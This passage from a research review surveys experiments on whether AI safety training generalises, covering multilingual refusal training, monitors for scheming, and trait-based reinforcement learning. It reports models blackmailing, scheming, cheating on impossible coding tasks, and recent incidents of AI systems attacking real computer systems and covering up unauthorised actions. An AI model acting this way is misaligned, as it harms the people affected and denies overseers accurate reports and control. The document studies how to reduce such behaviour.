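| Language-model agent | Plain | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

In the linear experiment, the error floor is about 90 times higher with the safe teacher.

The language-model agent managed customer records, with 24 tasks for training and six for testing. When it copied the plain teacher, it did almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. When it copied the safe teacher, its error was more than 50% higher on new tasks than on familiar ones. The agent had only one billion parameters and learned purely by imitation, so larger models or other training methods might transfer safety better.

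### Do more kinds of situation help?

If a shortage of domains is the problem, adding some should help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this in a simple way. They started with training conversations in which users make harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the task. Even so, the model's behaviour in the agentic tests improved faster during training than with the original conversations. They call the effect substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results, and the second description seems safer.

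Languages can be domains too. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained two sizes of Llama model to decline harmful requests, using 2,889 examples in each language. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers in six European languages with relatively little training text.

| Training languages | Training examples | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 70 billion parameters |
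|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages, including English | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12, including the six in the test | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

For the larger model, training in five more languages lowered the rate of unsafe answers in languages still absent from training. Adding the test languages lowered it much further. For the smaller model, the rate rose at each step. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the 12-language set as the best for both sizes, but their averages for the smaller model contradict this. The number of examples also grew with the number of languages, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples.

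*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests why safety training in English may not be enough. In the models it examined, prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns that represent harm in English. The evidence is correlational, so it does not show that this weak connection causes unsafe answers.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added more kinds of safety data to the training of monitors, which are models that flag misbehaviour by other models. This consistently helped them detect scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, but detection of some other kinds of failure did not improve or got worse. Adding domains to a monitor's training, as with the 200 environments for image-based agents, does not reliably help.

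### Same questions, better answers

The most effective training set in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the AI answers thoughtfully. These conversations did not resemble the agentic tests, because the AI had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of scenarios written to resemble those tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in the audits.

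The number of domains doesn't predict this, because the advice set is one more kind of chat. Its questions came from different sections of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, so they may have covered a wider range of ethical issues. But variety in the questions can't be the whole explanation. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the process for writing the questions was the same. Leaving out a step that improved the questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

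An experiment at OpenAI had a similar control. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 subject areas, including health, law and engineering. The model did significantly better than a baseline on seven of ten representative tests from outside the training data. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not do significantly better on any of the ten, so the gains depended on what was rewarded.

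A model trained on conversations from a single subject area, health, improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health and got significantly worse on one. Its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

One extra domain can therefore improve behaviour in many others. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of text, and the other 95% of its reinforcement learning data was the usual mixture. Its coding score of 0.40 also leaves much room for improvement, so the result does not imply that one domain is enough.

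Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main results on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suggest that their data may not have been good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

### What does a reason add?

The argument from unlimited data assumes that training examples consist of inputs and correct answers. An answer that includes its reasons contains more information. Suppose one model avoids blackmail because it expects to get caught, and another because blackmail is wrong. Both behave well in every training scenario, but they would explain their choices differently. Training on good explanations could favour the second model without adding any new situations, which would change which rule the model learns as well as how quickly it learns.

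This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what the model already knows. A model can apply "don't misuse private information" to a new situation only if it can recognise private information there. It would have learned to recognise it from pretraining, which covers far more kinds of situation than safety training does. CLIP-based models depended on their pretraining in the same way.

A model might also learn to give good reasons without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues' main result is evidence against this, because training on advice changed the model's actions in the tests as well as what it wrote. But they still found a difference between the beliefs that trained models attributed to Claude and those they gave as their own.

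It is less clear whether written documents can teach reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found much less transfer. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs choose a good action over a bad one. The documents explained why the AI avoided the bad one. The model did better on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In agentic tests, however, its average score did not differ significantly from that of a model without this training, or of one trained on documents in which AIs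 choose the bad action.

So including reasons is not enough by itself. OpenAI deliberately did no safety training after the documents, whereas Anthropic's researchers followed theirs with some examples of good conduct in chat. Anthropic's documents also described the character the model would play. Either difference, or the quality of the documents, could explain the conflicting results.

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every main model since Claude Opus 4.5, but these methods have not solved the problem. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character still often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one research team's overall judgement, not a measurement. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover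 up unauthorised actions.
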